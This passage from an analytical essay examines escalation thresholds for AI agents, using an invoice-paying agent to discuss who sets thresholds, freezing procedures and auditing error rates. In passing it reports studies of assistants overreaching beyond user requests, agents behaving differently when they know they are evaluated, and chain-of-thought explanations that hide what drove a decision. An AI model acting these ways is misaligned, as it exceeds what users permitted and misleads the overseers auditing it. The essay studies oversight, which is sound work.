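Some people adapt to a known law to comply with it, not to evade it. Casey and Niblett observe that most drivers want to obey traffic lights that prevent accidents, and timely information helps them do so. Similarly, a supplier who knows that new bank details will hold up a payment can telephone the company before sending the invoice. The company then has better evidence and pays sooner.

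Where evasion is the bigger danger, as in tax, Casey and Niblett suggest delayed revelation, an idea that the law professor Saul Levmore explored in 1999. The government would fix the content of the law before anyone acts but keep it hidden until afterwards. Because the content is already fixed, officials couldn't change it to target a taxpayer they dislike. Taxpayers couldn't search the text for loopholes, so they would have to try to comply with its purpose, as they would under a standard.

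Delayed revelation keeps the law consistent but deprives people of notice and the ability to plan. Even an honest taxpayer acts without knowing what the law requires, and may find out later that he guessed wrong. Casey and Niblett accept this and would use the method only where uncertainty matters less than evasion. The method also works only if the government can show afterwards that it did not change the content, for example by lodging a copy with somebody both sides trust. The content may not stay secret, since taxpayers can learn something about it from each revealed decision unless it changes again.

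A company can hide its threshold from outsiders and still give it to the agent and the managers. A government cannot hide a threshold from taxpayers who must obey it themselves. When a company hides its threshold, honest suppliers are left uncertain along with dishonest ones, because the company needs the threshold precisely when it cannot tell them apart.

A secret limit in dollars would not stay secret for long. A fraudster could find it by billing $100, then $200, and so on until his $600 invoice went to a clerk, who might see nothing odd about it. By then he would have collected $1,500. A computed threshold is harder to discover this way, because the result also depends on the supplier's record, the bank details and whatever else affects the agent's confidence. For the same reason, an honest supplier finds it harder to guess when she will be paid. The company can help her plan, without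 disclosing the threshold, by publicly promising to pay or query every invoice within two working days.

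## Who decides what the threshold should achieve

Somebody has to choose what goes into the threshold, whether or not suppliers can foresee it. Markou objects that computing certainty only moves discretion, the room to choose a result that no earlier decision has fixed, into measurement. When a clerk hesitates over a doubtful invoice, the supplier can telephone and argue with her. Once software makes the comparison, the result looks like arithmetic, but it depends on a judgement that somebody made months earlier when choosing the settings.

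### Choices that computing does not remove

A company that computes its threshold still has at least five things to decide.

| Choice | In the accounts department | Who may end up making it |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | Losing little money, interrupting few people, paying suppliers on time, or some mixture | The finance director, or nobody |
| The price of each harm | $4 for a check, $400 for a false payment, perhaps something for a late one | A manager, or a model that estimates the loss |
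| The facts the software may consider | Payment history, bank details, the supplier's country | Whoever connects the data |
| The model | Which model, which version, which instructions | The software department and the vendor |
| The right to change any of these | Who can edit the settings, and when a change takes effect | Whoever has the password |

Small differences in the cost assigned to asking can change what the agent does. Suppose it is 0.98 sure of a $400 invoice. If a check costs $4, the threshold is 0.99, so the agent asks. If the company also counts $6 for the trouble that a late payment causes the supplier, asking costs $10, the threshold falls to 0.975, and the agent pays. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the choice between them depends on whether the company should count the supplier's trouble.

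The choice of facts matters as much. Casey and Niblett point out that data on crimes committed by people on bail may partly reflect the biases and resources of the police. The company's records have a similar weakness. If the clerks have always checked foreign suppliers more closely, the records will show more false invoices from abroad, and software trained on them will send more foreign invoices for checking. Somebody has to decide whether the software may use the supplier's country. Casey and Niblett argue that the lawmaker has to decide whether fair treatment is part of the objective, because until then nobody can say what counts as an error. They reject the common description of such decisions as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

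So the charge that discretion remains is correct, but computing does not always hide it. Software needs an objective and weights before it can run, whereas legislatures and judges can leave their aims unstated. A company that records $4 and $400 in a settings file reveals more about its priorities than one that writes "$500" in a manual. Its discretion is hidden when nobody writes those amounts down or the people affected can't see them.

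### When the objective is incomplete or missing

Software told only to minimise accidents would set every speed limit at zero. Similarly, an agent told only to avoid mistaken payments would in practice ask about every invoice. It would assign no cost to a question, so c would be zero and the threshold, 1 − c/w, would be 1. The agent would then ask whenever it was less than certain. At 1,000 invoices a month and six minutes each, the clerks would spend 100 hours a month answering. They might soon approve invoices without reading them, and the company would then pay for the checks and still lose money to false invoices. An agent told only to avoid interruptions would pay every invoice without asking.

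Few companies would write either goal down, but an instruction such as "be careful with payments" comes close to the first, because it names a harm without limiting what may be given up to prevent it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platforms the agent may use, what it must report, and how often it should seek the user's consent. Kolt, a law professor, compares these gaps with the old problems a principal faces when hiring a person as an agent, who knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion, and may not be loyal. Principals have traditionally relied on incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt warns that these may not work on AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and scale.

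A program that optimises an explicit formula can't run without an objective, but an agent built on a language model can. If nobody tells it how to weigh a wrong payment against an unnecessary question, it still either pays or asks, and its behaviour implies a weighting that nobody chose. The implicit thresholds that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found reflect weightings of this kind.

For the same reason, one advantage over judges that Casey and Niblett claim for algorithms does not carry over to language models. They write that judges may inject their own preferences into a law's objective and that algorithms will not. A language model has tendencies from its training that can have the same effect. A company that leaves out the objective in effect delegates that choice to the vendor, which may not know what tendencies its training produced.

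### Asking users to write the rules

An agent's users could state their wishes beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who had no professional background in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Eleven actions were needed for what the user had asked. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

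One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions before the study, letting eight run and passing ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group began by setting four standing rules to "allow", "ask" or "never", one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

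| | User approves each action | Model sorts first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules got the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. The 14.5-point gap between them and the group helped by the model was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Necessary actions mostly went through in all three groups, and participants in all three reported a high degree of control. The rules did not reliably save time either. The third group took 129 seconds on average, including the time spent writing rules, and the first took 142.

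Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 cases of overreach back to users, who approved 133 of them, while only 15 ran automatically under "allow". In Kaplow's terms, "ask" is a standard that users set for themselves, because they decide its content only when a case arises. Yan describes the result as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule.

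The approval rate in the last column partly reflects which participants were asked. Those who chose "never" for private information saw no questions about it, so those who did see them were probably more permissive to begin with. This can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the rule-writing group, but the result was similar among participants recruited before that change, 16 of whom had written rules. The study can't show why the rule writers approved so much. It was a short simulation with no real money at stake, and its four broad categories may have left people little choice but "ask".

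The researcher also chose the label "overreach." When the assistant asked 31 rule-writers about phoning the airport to confirm the flight, all of them approved, and most people would probably consider the call helpful. Whether buying $12 of travel insurance goes too far depends on what the user wanted from the assistant, which the rules were supposed to state.

For a computed threshold, the user has to put a price on each harm, for cases he hasn't yet seen, rather than choose among three words. Yan suggests that software could show people, before they choose a rule, which actions it would send back to them. Similar software could run a proposed set of prices over an accounts manager's invoices from last month and show her that pricing a check at $2 instead of $4 would send her, say, forty more questions. She would still have to decide whether that was too many.

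### Learning the threshold from past approvals

If people won't state an objective, software could infer one from what they approve. Yan proposes a modest version in which, after repeated approvals of messages to one recipient, the system would suggest a rule allowing messages to that person, and the user would confirm it. Casey and Niblett discuss a larger version, a shortcut in which software learns from past judges' decisions. They warn about changing aims, shared biases, the loss of new cases to learn from, and situations that seldom arise. These warnings also apply to learning from clerks' approvals.

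Suppose the clerks approved almost everything during last winter's shortage because the company was desperate to keep its suppliers. Software trained on those decisions will keep paying freely after the shortage ends. The log records what the clerks approved but probably not why.

Learning from many clerks evens out the habits of an unusually strict or lenient one, but preserves any habit they share. Yan's figures show how much the method of collecting approvals can matter. Software could be designed to permit an action whenever more than half of the people asked had approved it. If it learned from the participants who approved each action separately, it would permit one of the seven cases of overreach, the call to the airport, compared with six if it learned from those who had written rules, including reading the user's private messages. Both groups had read the same descriptions of the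 actions. Some of the difference comes from the missing people who chose "never", but software that had only a log of approvals could not account for them.

The agent also gets fewer human decisions to learn from. Once it pays a landlord without asking, no clerk looks at the rent bill again, and the software learns nothing more about rent. Its only new examples are the invoices it still escalates, which are unusual by definition, so they don't show whether its confidence about ordinary invoices remains justified. For some cases, such as the supplier that has just gone bankrupt, there may never have been enough examples.

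In a footnote, Casey and Niblett add a limit that matters more here than any of the four warnings. They say that copying past decisions is never the right method where people try to evade the law. Invoice fraud is one such case. If the agent pays whatever resembles the invoices that clerks approved last year, a fraudster only needs to copy one of them. The company could still use past approvals to suggest a price for a question or to find suppliers that clerks never query, as long as somebody judged each suggestion on its merits.

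### Who should choose

In medicine, the dispute over who should choose what the threshold achieves has already begun. Utah is running a pilot programme in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and a bill before the United States Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a prescriber. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians, and 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without an escalation threshold.

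The clinicians also compared two versions of such a threshold with having none, on a scale from 1 (much worse for patient safety) to 5 (much better). On average, they rated a calibrated version 3.71 and an uncalibrated one 2.06, so they thought asking at the wrong times was worse than never asking.

They agreed much less about who should have primary responsibility for setting the threshold, and no single party won a majority. In total, 59.5% chose regulators, independent clinical boards or panels that include patients, while 5.3% chose AI companies. The remaining 35% or so chose hospitals, the clinician who would review the case, or some other arrangement.

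These answers come mostly from one university-associated hospital system and from people with little enthusiasm for the idea. At most 5% supported letting AI write new prescriptions without a clinician's approval. The 59.5% is also weaker than it sounds, because a drug regulator and a panel of patients might want very different thresholds. The survey asked about a single number, whereas a computed threshold divides the responsibility further, since a regulator could set how heavily a missed drug interaction counts while the hospital chose the model and decided which records it could read.

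The formula gives some support to the distrust of AI companies, because whoever sets the threshold is likely to base it on their own costs. Suppose the invoice agent's vendor must refund only $20 of a mistaken $400 payment, and each question costs the vendor $4 on average because some customers leave for a less intrusive product. The vendor's best threshold is then 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. At that threshold, an agent that is 0.9 sure of the invoice with the changed bank details would pay it. The expected loss is $2 for the vendor and $38 for the company, although a $4 check would have avoided both. A finance officer who takes the blame for fraud but never answers the questions has the opposite incentive, and would set the threshold close to 1.

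Casey and Niblett make a similar point about private providers of legal software. They cite law professor Dan Burk's observation that private copyright enforcers may concentrate on reducing infringement, and they note that private software may correct only one type of error. Where providers have their own interests, Casey and Niblett would have the government supply the software or regulate the firms that do. A company can do something similar on a small scale by keeping the prices and the comparison in software it controls.

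LaRocco and colleagues also asked who was responsible when a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the agent had prescribed. On average, respondents assigned more responsibility to the AI company, the regulator and the hospital than to the clinician and the patient, and the researchers conclude that the institutions that bear responsibility should also have authority over the design. Respondents blamed the patient least, which lowers the average for individuals. The gap between institutions and individuals was narrowest when the agent had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed with the prescription. The principle is still sensible, because a party that bears the consequences of both mistakes and interruptions has a reason to take both into account.

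### Freezing the procedure

A defender of computed thresholds can accept that people make all these choices but say that the timing matters. Casey and Niblett argue that a government could commit itself to a law's objective when it enacts the law, and use software that prevents anyone from intervening once a citizen has acted. The software could still take account of facts that arise later.

The company might fix the accounts department's formula, prices, permitted facts and model in January. In June an invoice arrives from a supplier who has just sued the company. A manager who wants to make him wait cannot raise the threshold for him or lower it for her brother-in-law. She may have chosen bad prices in January, but she chose them without knowing whom they would help or hurt. Precommitment therefore answers the favouritism part of the charge, even if nobody understands how the model reaches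 its estimates. The $500 limit protects the supplier in the same way, but it does not use what the company knows about him.

Commitment requires some restraint in overriding the software. Casey and Niblett accept that people should step in when an error is obvious, as when image software mislabels an object that anyone can recognise. They warn against overriding accurate results that only look wrong, because doing so defeats the software's purpose. Where commitment is the main aim, they would keep human intervention to a minimum.

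An escalation threshold can't follow that advice fully, because asking invites a human to intervene. The company has committed to which invoices reach a person, but not to what that person does next. If the agent escalates the invoice from the supplier who sued, the manager can leave it unanswered for a month. In Yan's study, the model asked at the same points for every participant and flagged every case of overreach, but users still approved 46% of those cases. A company that also wants to commit to what happens after escalation needs a separate rule for the person who answers, such as a deadline or a list of acceptable reasons for refusing.

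Freezing the settings also fails if somebody can alter the inputs. The manager could mark her brother-in-law as a long-standing supplier in May, and in June the frozen procedure would treat him as one. If a model estimates the loss from each invoice as it arrives, the price was never frozen, and the wording of the invoice may influence it. A manager with the right to change the prices can also do so on Thursday, before an invoice she expects on Friday, and call it a general reform. The company can make this harder by requiring every change to apply to all suppliers and take effect a month after somebody records it.

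The vendor is harder to constrain. A company can freeze its own settings, but it usually rents the model, and a new version may assign higher confidence to the same invoices and ask about fewer of them. The vendor may not have intended this, or it may have trained the model to interrupt less because customers prefer that. The accounts department would welcome the drop in questions either way, and couldn't tell from the drop alone whether the model had become more accurate. If the company can't stay on the old version, it has to treat the update as a new procedure and have someone compare the two versions on past invoices before approving it.

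Even a frozen procedure may bind the company only for as long as the company wants. In Casey and Niblett's argument, a government commits itself in order to protect citizens. A company can unlock software that it locked itself, and a supplier who never saw the settings has no way to object. The supplier is better protected if the contract requires the company to apply the same procedure to every supplier and gives him a remedy if it doesn't.

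Freezing also preserves mistakes. If fraudsters start forging a real supplier's letterhead in March, the company will keep paying them until somebody changes the January procedure. The company could waive the month's delay in an emergency, but someone would then have to decide what counts as an emergency, and that person would have much of the discretion that freezing the procedure was supposed to remove.

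## Whether anyone can check a computed threshold

Freezing the procedure protects a supplier only if somebody can find out whether the company followed it and whether it worked. Suppose the agent paid the $400 invoice with the changed bank details, and the invoice turned out to be false. An auditor would want to know whether the agent obeyed its threshold, whether the software applied the formula correctly, whether the agent's probability estimate was right, and whether the company chose a sensible objective.

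| Question | Fixed limit of $500 | Computed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent obey? | Compare each amount with $500 | Compare the logged probability with the logged threshold |
| Did the software apply the formula? | There is no formula | Recalculate the threshold from the logged costs |
| Were the probabilities right? | There are no probabilities | Compare many probabilities with what happened |
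| Was the objective right? | Judge whether $500 is sensible | Judge the prices and the facts the software may use |

A log can show whether the agent obeyed the threshold and whether the formula was applied correctly. If it shows that the agent was 0.995 sure and the threshold was 0.99, the agent was entitled to pay. If it also shows the $4 and the $400 behind the threshold, anyone can confirm that 1 − 4/400 is 0.99. The company has to save these figures when the agent acts, because running the model again later may give a different probability. The payment could pass both checks and still be a bad decision, because the agent's true chance of being right was only 0.9.

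Under the fixed limit, the log needs to record little more than the amount of each invoice and whether the agent asked. A new employee could check a year of payments in an afternoon. The limit may not catch more fraud than a computed threshold. Nobody knows how many false invoices for less than $500 get through, and finding out would take as much work under either approach. But the manager who set the limit never claimed that payments below it were 99% safe, so an auditor can confirm that the agent followed instructions without investigating suppliers. Under the computed threshold, the agent's permission to pay depends on a probability, and an auditor who cannot check that probability can confirm very little about whether the agent followed instructions.

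### One false invoice proves little

If an agent gives each of a hundred invoices a 0.99 probability of being genuine, about one of them should be false. An auditor who finds one false invoice therefore hasn't shown that the probabilities were wrong. A single case can refute only a probability of 0 or 1. Likewise, if the agent held back an invoice it gave a 0.9 probability of being genuine, the supplier can't refute that probability by proving the invoice genuine, because 0.9 already meant it probably was.

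The auditor has to compare the agent's probabilities with the results over many cases, and the answer depends on which cases she groups together. Suppose the agent gave 1,000 invoices a 0.99 chance of being genuine, and 10 were false. The agent looks perfectly calibrated. Now suppose 900 of the invoices came from established suppliers and one of those was false, while 100 came from new suppliers and nine of those were false. About 99.9% of the established suppliers' invoices were genuine, compared with 91% of the new suppliers', so the agent was too cautious with the first group and far too confident with the second.

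An invoice from a new supplier also belongs to other groups, such as foreign invoices, invoices below $500 and invoices that arrived on a Friday. Each group may have a different error rate, and the log doesn't show which group is the right comparison. In experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini looked calibrated on average but was far off on particular groups of cases. Qwen3.5-9B's miscalibration was easier to detect, because the model was overconfident in nearly every group, by up to 41 percentage points.

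A vendor can exploit this freedom by reporting only the groups where its model does well, and a critic can keep dividing the invoices until some group looks bad. If an agent's true error rate is 1% everywhere and the critic sorts 1,000 invoices into fifty groups of twenty, about nine groups will contain at least one error, which is a rate of 5% or more. The auditor therefore has to choose her groups before she sees the results.

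### How many checks it takes

Suppose the auditor checks n randomly chosen invoices from one group and finds no errors. If the true error rate were e, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − e)ⁿ

She can be 95% confident that the error rate is below e once this chance drops below 5%. For an error rate of 1%, that takes 299 checks, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For 0.2%, it takes 1,497.

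These error rates correspond to thresholds, so an agent that pays a $400 invoice at its threshold of 0.99 may be wrong 1% of the time. As before, the table assumes that a check costs $4 and that a mistake loses the whole payment.

| Invoice | Threshold | Highest acceptable error rate | Checks needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.99 | 1% | 299 |
| $900 | 0.9956 | 0.44% | 673 |
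| $2,000 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| $30,000 | 0.99987 | 0.013% | 22,467 |

Large invoices need the most evidence, but they are usually the rarest. A company that receives two $30,000 invoices a month would need more than 900 years to collect 22,467 of them.

If the auditor finds one error, she needs 473 checks in total instead of 299 to support an error rate below 1%. Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the threshold allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 checks without an error.

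Audits of AI systems are often much smaller. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a set of agents that find studies of human-AI collaboration and extract their results. A separate agent checked the figures taken from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. By the same arithmetic, this supports only the claim that fewer than 9.5% of papers contain such an error. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each step themselves, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal study of reliability.

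Testing an agent once on each task reveals even less. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested agents repeatedly on business tasks such as correcting the price in a contract. On one task involving a change request, the agent caused damage in 4 of 32 runs, so a single test would probably have missed it. Many other tasks showed no damage in eight runs, but by a slightly more cautious calculation than the one above, the true rate of damage on each could still be as high as 36.9%.

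### A finer threshold is harder to check

The company would probably also want to know the agent's error rate for each kind of invoice. Suppose it distinguishes fifty kinds, such as domestic rent, foreign software and first payments to builders. Supporting an error rate below 1% for each one takes 299 clean checks, or 14,950 in all. If the invoices were spread evenly across the kinds, the clerks would have to check every invoice the company receives for 15 months. That would take 1,495 hours and cost $59,800.

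Software that is supposed to suit each case would need to distinguish more than fifty kinds. The speed-limit program that Robinson imagined covered 1,080 situations, and checking a 1% claim about each would take 322,920 trips. If a threshold depends on the supplier's whole history, the wording of the email and the time of year, hardly any two invoices are alike. Using these details helps the threshold fit one invoice but leaves fewer similar invoices to compare it with. An auditor needs similar cases, as Kaplow's lawmaker does, because what she learns from one has to hold for others.

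A defender of computed thresholds could answer that the auditor should take all the invoices that the agent gave a probability of about 0.99, whatever their kind, and check whether about 1% of them were false. A company should run this test, but it measures only an average. The agent with 10 false invoices among 1,000 would pass this test perfectly, even though it misjudged 9% of the invoices from new suppliers.

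### What no method can guarantee

Better statistical methods can't fully remove this problem. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied methods that predict a range, such as a fall of 10 to 15 points in a patient's blood pressure. They wanted guarantees that hold without assumptions about how patients' features relate to their outcomes.

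A guarantee about the average patient is easy to get. Split conformal prediction fits a model to half of the past cases, measures its errors on the other half, and makes the predicted ranges wide enough to have covered about 95% of the outcomes in that second half. If new patients come from the same population as the old ones, their ranges will also be right at least 95% of the time. But the ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else.

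Each patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like her. Earlier researchers had proved that, without assumptions, a method can guarantee this only by giving ranges that are infinitely wide on average. If nobody with a patient's exact combination of age, history and symptoms has come to the clinic before, past cases can't rule out something unusual happening at that combination.

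Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that the ranges be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. One crude way to meet it is to make the ranges right 99.5% of the time on average. Then only 0.5% of patients get a wrong range, and even if they all belong to one group containing a tenth of the patients, they make up only 5% of that group. This makes everybody's range much wider. Barber and colleagues proved that when no two patients are exactly alike, no method can do essentially better than this crude one. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites later proofs of similar limits for other goals, such as estimating an average or median outcome for patients with given features.

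The theorem is about ranges, so it applies to invoices only by analogy. Suppose the company wants to promise that the agent is wrong at most 1% of the time in any group containing at least 2% of its payments, including groups a critic thinks of later. The crude method would require an overall error rate of 0.02%, or one payment in 5,000. A less accurate agent would have to ask about many more invoices, which is like giving a patient a range too wide to be useful.

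The company can avoid the problem by naming its groups beforehand. Barber and colleagues describe methods that give a separate guarantee for each group on a fixed list, and these work well if there are enough cases and the list isn't too complicated. Groups defined as "cases similar to this one" can be too complicated. For a slightly stricter version of the problem, Barber and colleagues showed that such groups bring back the original difficulty when each record contains more than twice as many measurements as there are past cases. A model that reads whole emails may use a very large number of details, so a list of fifty named kinds of invoice is safer.

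Assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes can also help, because a method can then learn about one patient from others who resemble her. The assumption seems reasonable for rent bills but is much weaker for fraud, since a fraudster tries to make a false invoice look genuine.

### When the outcomes are missing

The arithmetic so far assumes that the auditor can tell whether each decision was right. The bail study that Casey and Niblett cite in favour of algorithms shows how hard this can be. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) collected records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They set some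 aside for a final test and used the other 554,689 to build and test their software. They trained it on four-fifths of these records to predict who would fail to appear, based on age, current charge and criminal record, and tested it on the rest.

The judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. Nobody knows whether the others would have appeared, because they were in jail. The researchers could look up whether a defendant came to court when the software would have jailed someone a judge released, but they had no such record when it would have released someone a judge jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem.

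Researchers could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved from released ones with similar records, but the estimates can be wrong because judges see things that the records leave out. In the paper's example, judges never release young defendants with gang tattoos, and the records don't mention tattoos. Researchers would then estimate these defendants' risk from young people without tattoos, and the estimate would be too low.

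For part of their comparison, Kleinberg and colleagues avoided the assumption by comparing judges who see similar defendants. Lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse do, because which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers started with the defendants the most lenient judges had released, since they knew how those cases turned out, and let the software choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of the next fifth. The stricter judges had reduced missed court dates by 9.9% compared with the lenient ones, and the software would have reduced them by 20.1%.

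Software that made every decision would also release some people whom the judges had jailed, and for those people the researchers had to rely on the assumption. In the 2018 published version of the article, Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that such software could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. In the 2017 version, they also tested an extreme case in which everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court. The reduction in missed dates fell to about 14% and the reduction in jailing to about 19%, so the assumption accounts for much of the benefit but not all of it.

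Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether software that looked only at missed court dates would release more of the violent defendants. When it released as many people as the judges did, re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery fell by 13.3%. The share of black and Hispanic people in jail was nearly unchanged, at 90.1% with the software and 88.9% with the judges. The company could do a similar check by tracking late payments and lost suppliers, even if its formula counted only fraud. This works only for harms that somebody records. Kleinberg and colleagues would not make the same claims about sentencing, which also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse, because nobody had measured these.

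### Auditing payments that nobody looked at

With an invoice agent, most of the missing outcomes are for payments it makes without asking. When the agent asks, a clerk investigates and usually learns whether the invoice is genuine. When it pays without asking, some mistakes are still discovered, for example because a real supplier complains that her money went to somebody else. But a fictitious supplier won't complain, and a real one may keep quiet about being paid twice.

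*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to judge a rule only by the cases it sends to a human. Its agent investigated 60 possible frauds and reached the right verdict on 39. The rule sent only two cases to a human, and the agent had been wrong about both. Someone who looked only at those two would have concluded that the rule worked perfectly, but 19 of the 58 verdicts that the agent reached alone were also wrong. The researchers present the result as exploratory because the sample was small and they wrote the rule after looking at the same cases.

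Counting known mistakes gives only a minimum error rate. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, divides the number of confirmed failures by the number of all cases and describes the result as a lower bound on the true rate. Cases that nobody inspected count as neither failures nor successes.

The company can fill the gap by having a clerk check a random sample of the payments the agent made alone. The bail study relied partly on chance for this, but the company can draw its own random sample. To learn about the people judges jail, a court would have to release some of them, whereas checking a genuine invoice costs the company only $4.

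Suppose the agent asks about 60 of the company's 1,000 monthly invoices and pays the other 940 without asking. If a clerk checks one in twenty of those payments, she examines 47 a month, which takes under five hours and costs $188. If she finds no errors for about six and a half months, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of these payments are wrong. Getting the same assurance for each of fifty kinds of invoice would take more than 26 years, even if the invoices were spread evenly across the kinds. By then the model would have changed many times, and the earlier checks would be weak evidence about the current one.

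The company could sample more heavily where mistakes seem likely or expensive. If it checks one in ten payments to new suppliers and one in a hundred to established ones, each error it finds among the established suppliers has to count ten times as much. It can't skip the payments that look safe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reviewing flagged cases to estimate false alarms and sampling unflagged ones to estimate misses, and warns against sampling only easy cases. It also warns that an agent may behave differently if it is aware of being evaluated, so the company should draw the sample after the agent has decided. An audit after payment can't reverse a bad transfer, but it can show whether later ones are likely to be safe.

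Random checks may help the clerks too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation in industrial control rooms takes over the routine work that kept operators familiar with the system. A clerk who sees only the agent's strangest invoices may forget what a normal one looks like. The paper notes that researchers have not measured whether this happens to people who oversee software agents.

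A company can also use the agent's confidence to choose which decisions to audit. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) looks for policies that keep uncaught errors below a chosen level with as few audits as possible. Its guarantee holds however the errors arise, which is useful when fraudsters keep changing their methods. But it covers the stream of decisions as a whole, not each kind of decision, and it assumes that the auditor catches every error in the decisions she checks. If a clerk catches only 80% of the false invoices she checks, 299 clean checks support an error rate below 1.25%, not 1%.

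The evidence for giving the auditing to another model is weak, even though a model could check all 14,950 invoices overnight. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long analytical tasks in which they sometimes ought to stop. Experts reviewed 60 pieces of the agents' work without knowing which agent had produced them. Three language models that judged the work agreed only moderately with the experts and also disagreed with one another, so *DMAIC-Bench* reports the experts' figures. A company could use a model to choose suspicious payments for the clerks to check, but it would still need people to find out how often the model was wrong.

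### Reasons and records

None of these audits explains a particular decision. Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, describe a future in which people constantly receive legal instructions from a system nobody can explain, and ignoring an instruction becomes evidence for the prosecution. They ask how a defendant could cross-examine a computer, or find the instructions other people received in order to show that the system had treated her unequally.

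Penney and Schneier cite the Breathalyzer as a precedent. It estimates from a driver's breath how much alcohol is in the blood. American courts have found serious flaws in these devices and their software, but defendants struggle to get the code. Courts have ordered disclosure in a few cases, usually after years of expensive litigation. Penney and Schneier expect AI companies to guard their systems as closely as Breathalyzer makers do. They want laws that require such systems to be explainable, and suggest that a system too complex to explain perhaps should not be used in law.

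Casey and Niblett had answered this kind of objection four years earlier. They think it compares software with an idealised judge, because the human brain is "even more of a black box" than an algorithm. A judge may reach a decision for reasons other than those in her written opinion, and lower-court judges constantly rule on motions without writing one. Casey and Niblett would instead require transparency about which objective people gave the software, how they chose that objective, how they programmed the software and selected the data, and how well the software performed in audits.

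They are right that a judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and their list would help an auditor answer most of the questions about the invoice agent. But it doesn't do much for a driver who thinks the software was wrong about her. Audit data can show that the software is right 99% of the time, which doesn't help her if she believes her case is in the other 1%. Even an insincere opinion gives her something to contest. If a judge writes that the driver was going too fast for a wet road, the driver can bring evidence that the road was dry, and an appeal court can consider it whatever the judge's real reasons were.

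A driver could also challenge a threshold set by software without anybody understanding the model. If the log records that the dashboard treated the road as wet, the driver can prove that it was dry, and the court can run the software again with the correction. This requires access to the inputs and a working copy of the software, so it would not help a defendant if the prosecution's supplier refused to provide them. The Breathalyzer disputes suggest that refusal is a real danger. Casey and Niblett also expect some private providers to conceal how their algorithms work.

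Penney and Schneier would still object to an unexplained system in a criminal case. They are more willing to accept personalised legal commands in routine administration where fundamental rights are not at stake. Paying invoices is closer to routine administration than to a prosecution.

A language model can also give reasons for its decisions, which older prediction software usually could not. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. An agent could record that it paid because the letterhead and order number matched, and an auditor might take this for an explanation. Researchers test such explanations by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on the hint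 less than 20% of the time. It also reports evidence that reasoning models are more honest about this than models that answer directly, but "far from perfect".

The reliability of a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, seems to vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, according to a review of earlier tests in *Lie to Me* (2026). The paper also notes that one encouraging comparison used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggested an answer. A model's reasoning may also reveal more than its answer to the user, a gap that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines in openly available models. A more optimistic 2025 post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a chain of thought can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. The chain of thought is therefore a good place for an auditor to look for clues, but it doesn't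 prove that a payment was sound.

The company can test a stated reason directly. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factors the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implied. If the agent says it held an invoice because the bank details had changed, the auditor can restore the old details and run it again several times, since the answers may vary. If the agent still holds the invoice, something else was responsible. The supplier could ask for the same test without seeing the formula. But a reason can pass this test and still be a poor one. For example, an agent may accurately report that it paid an invoice because the letterhead matched, even though a forged letterhead would also match.

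## Using fixed limits and computed thresholds together

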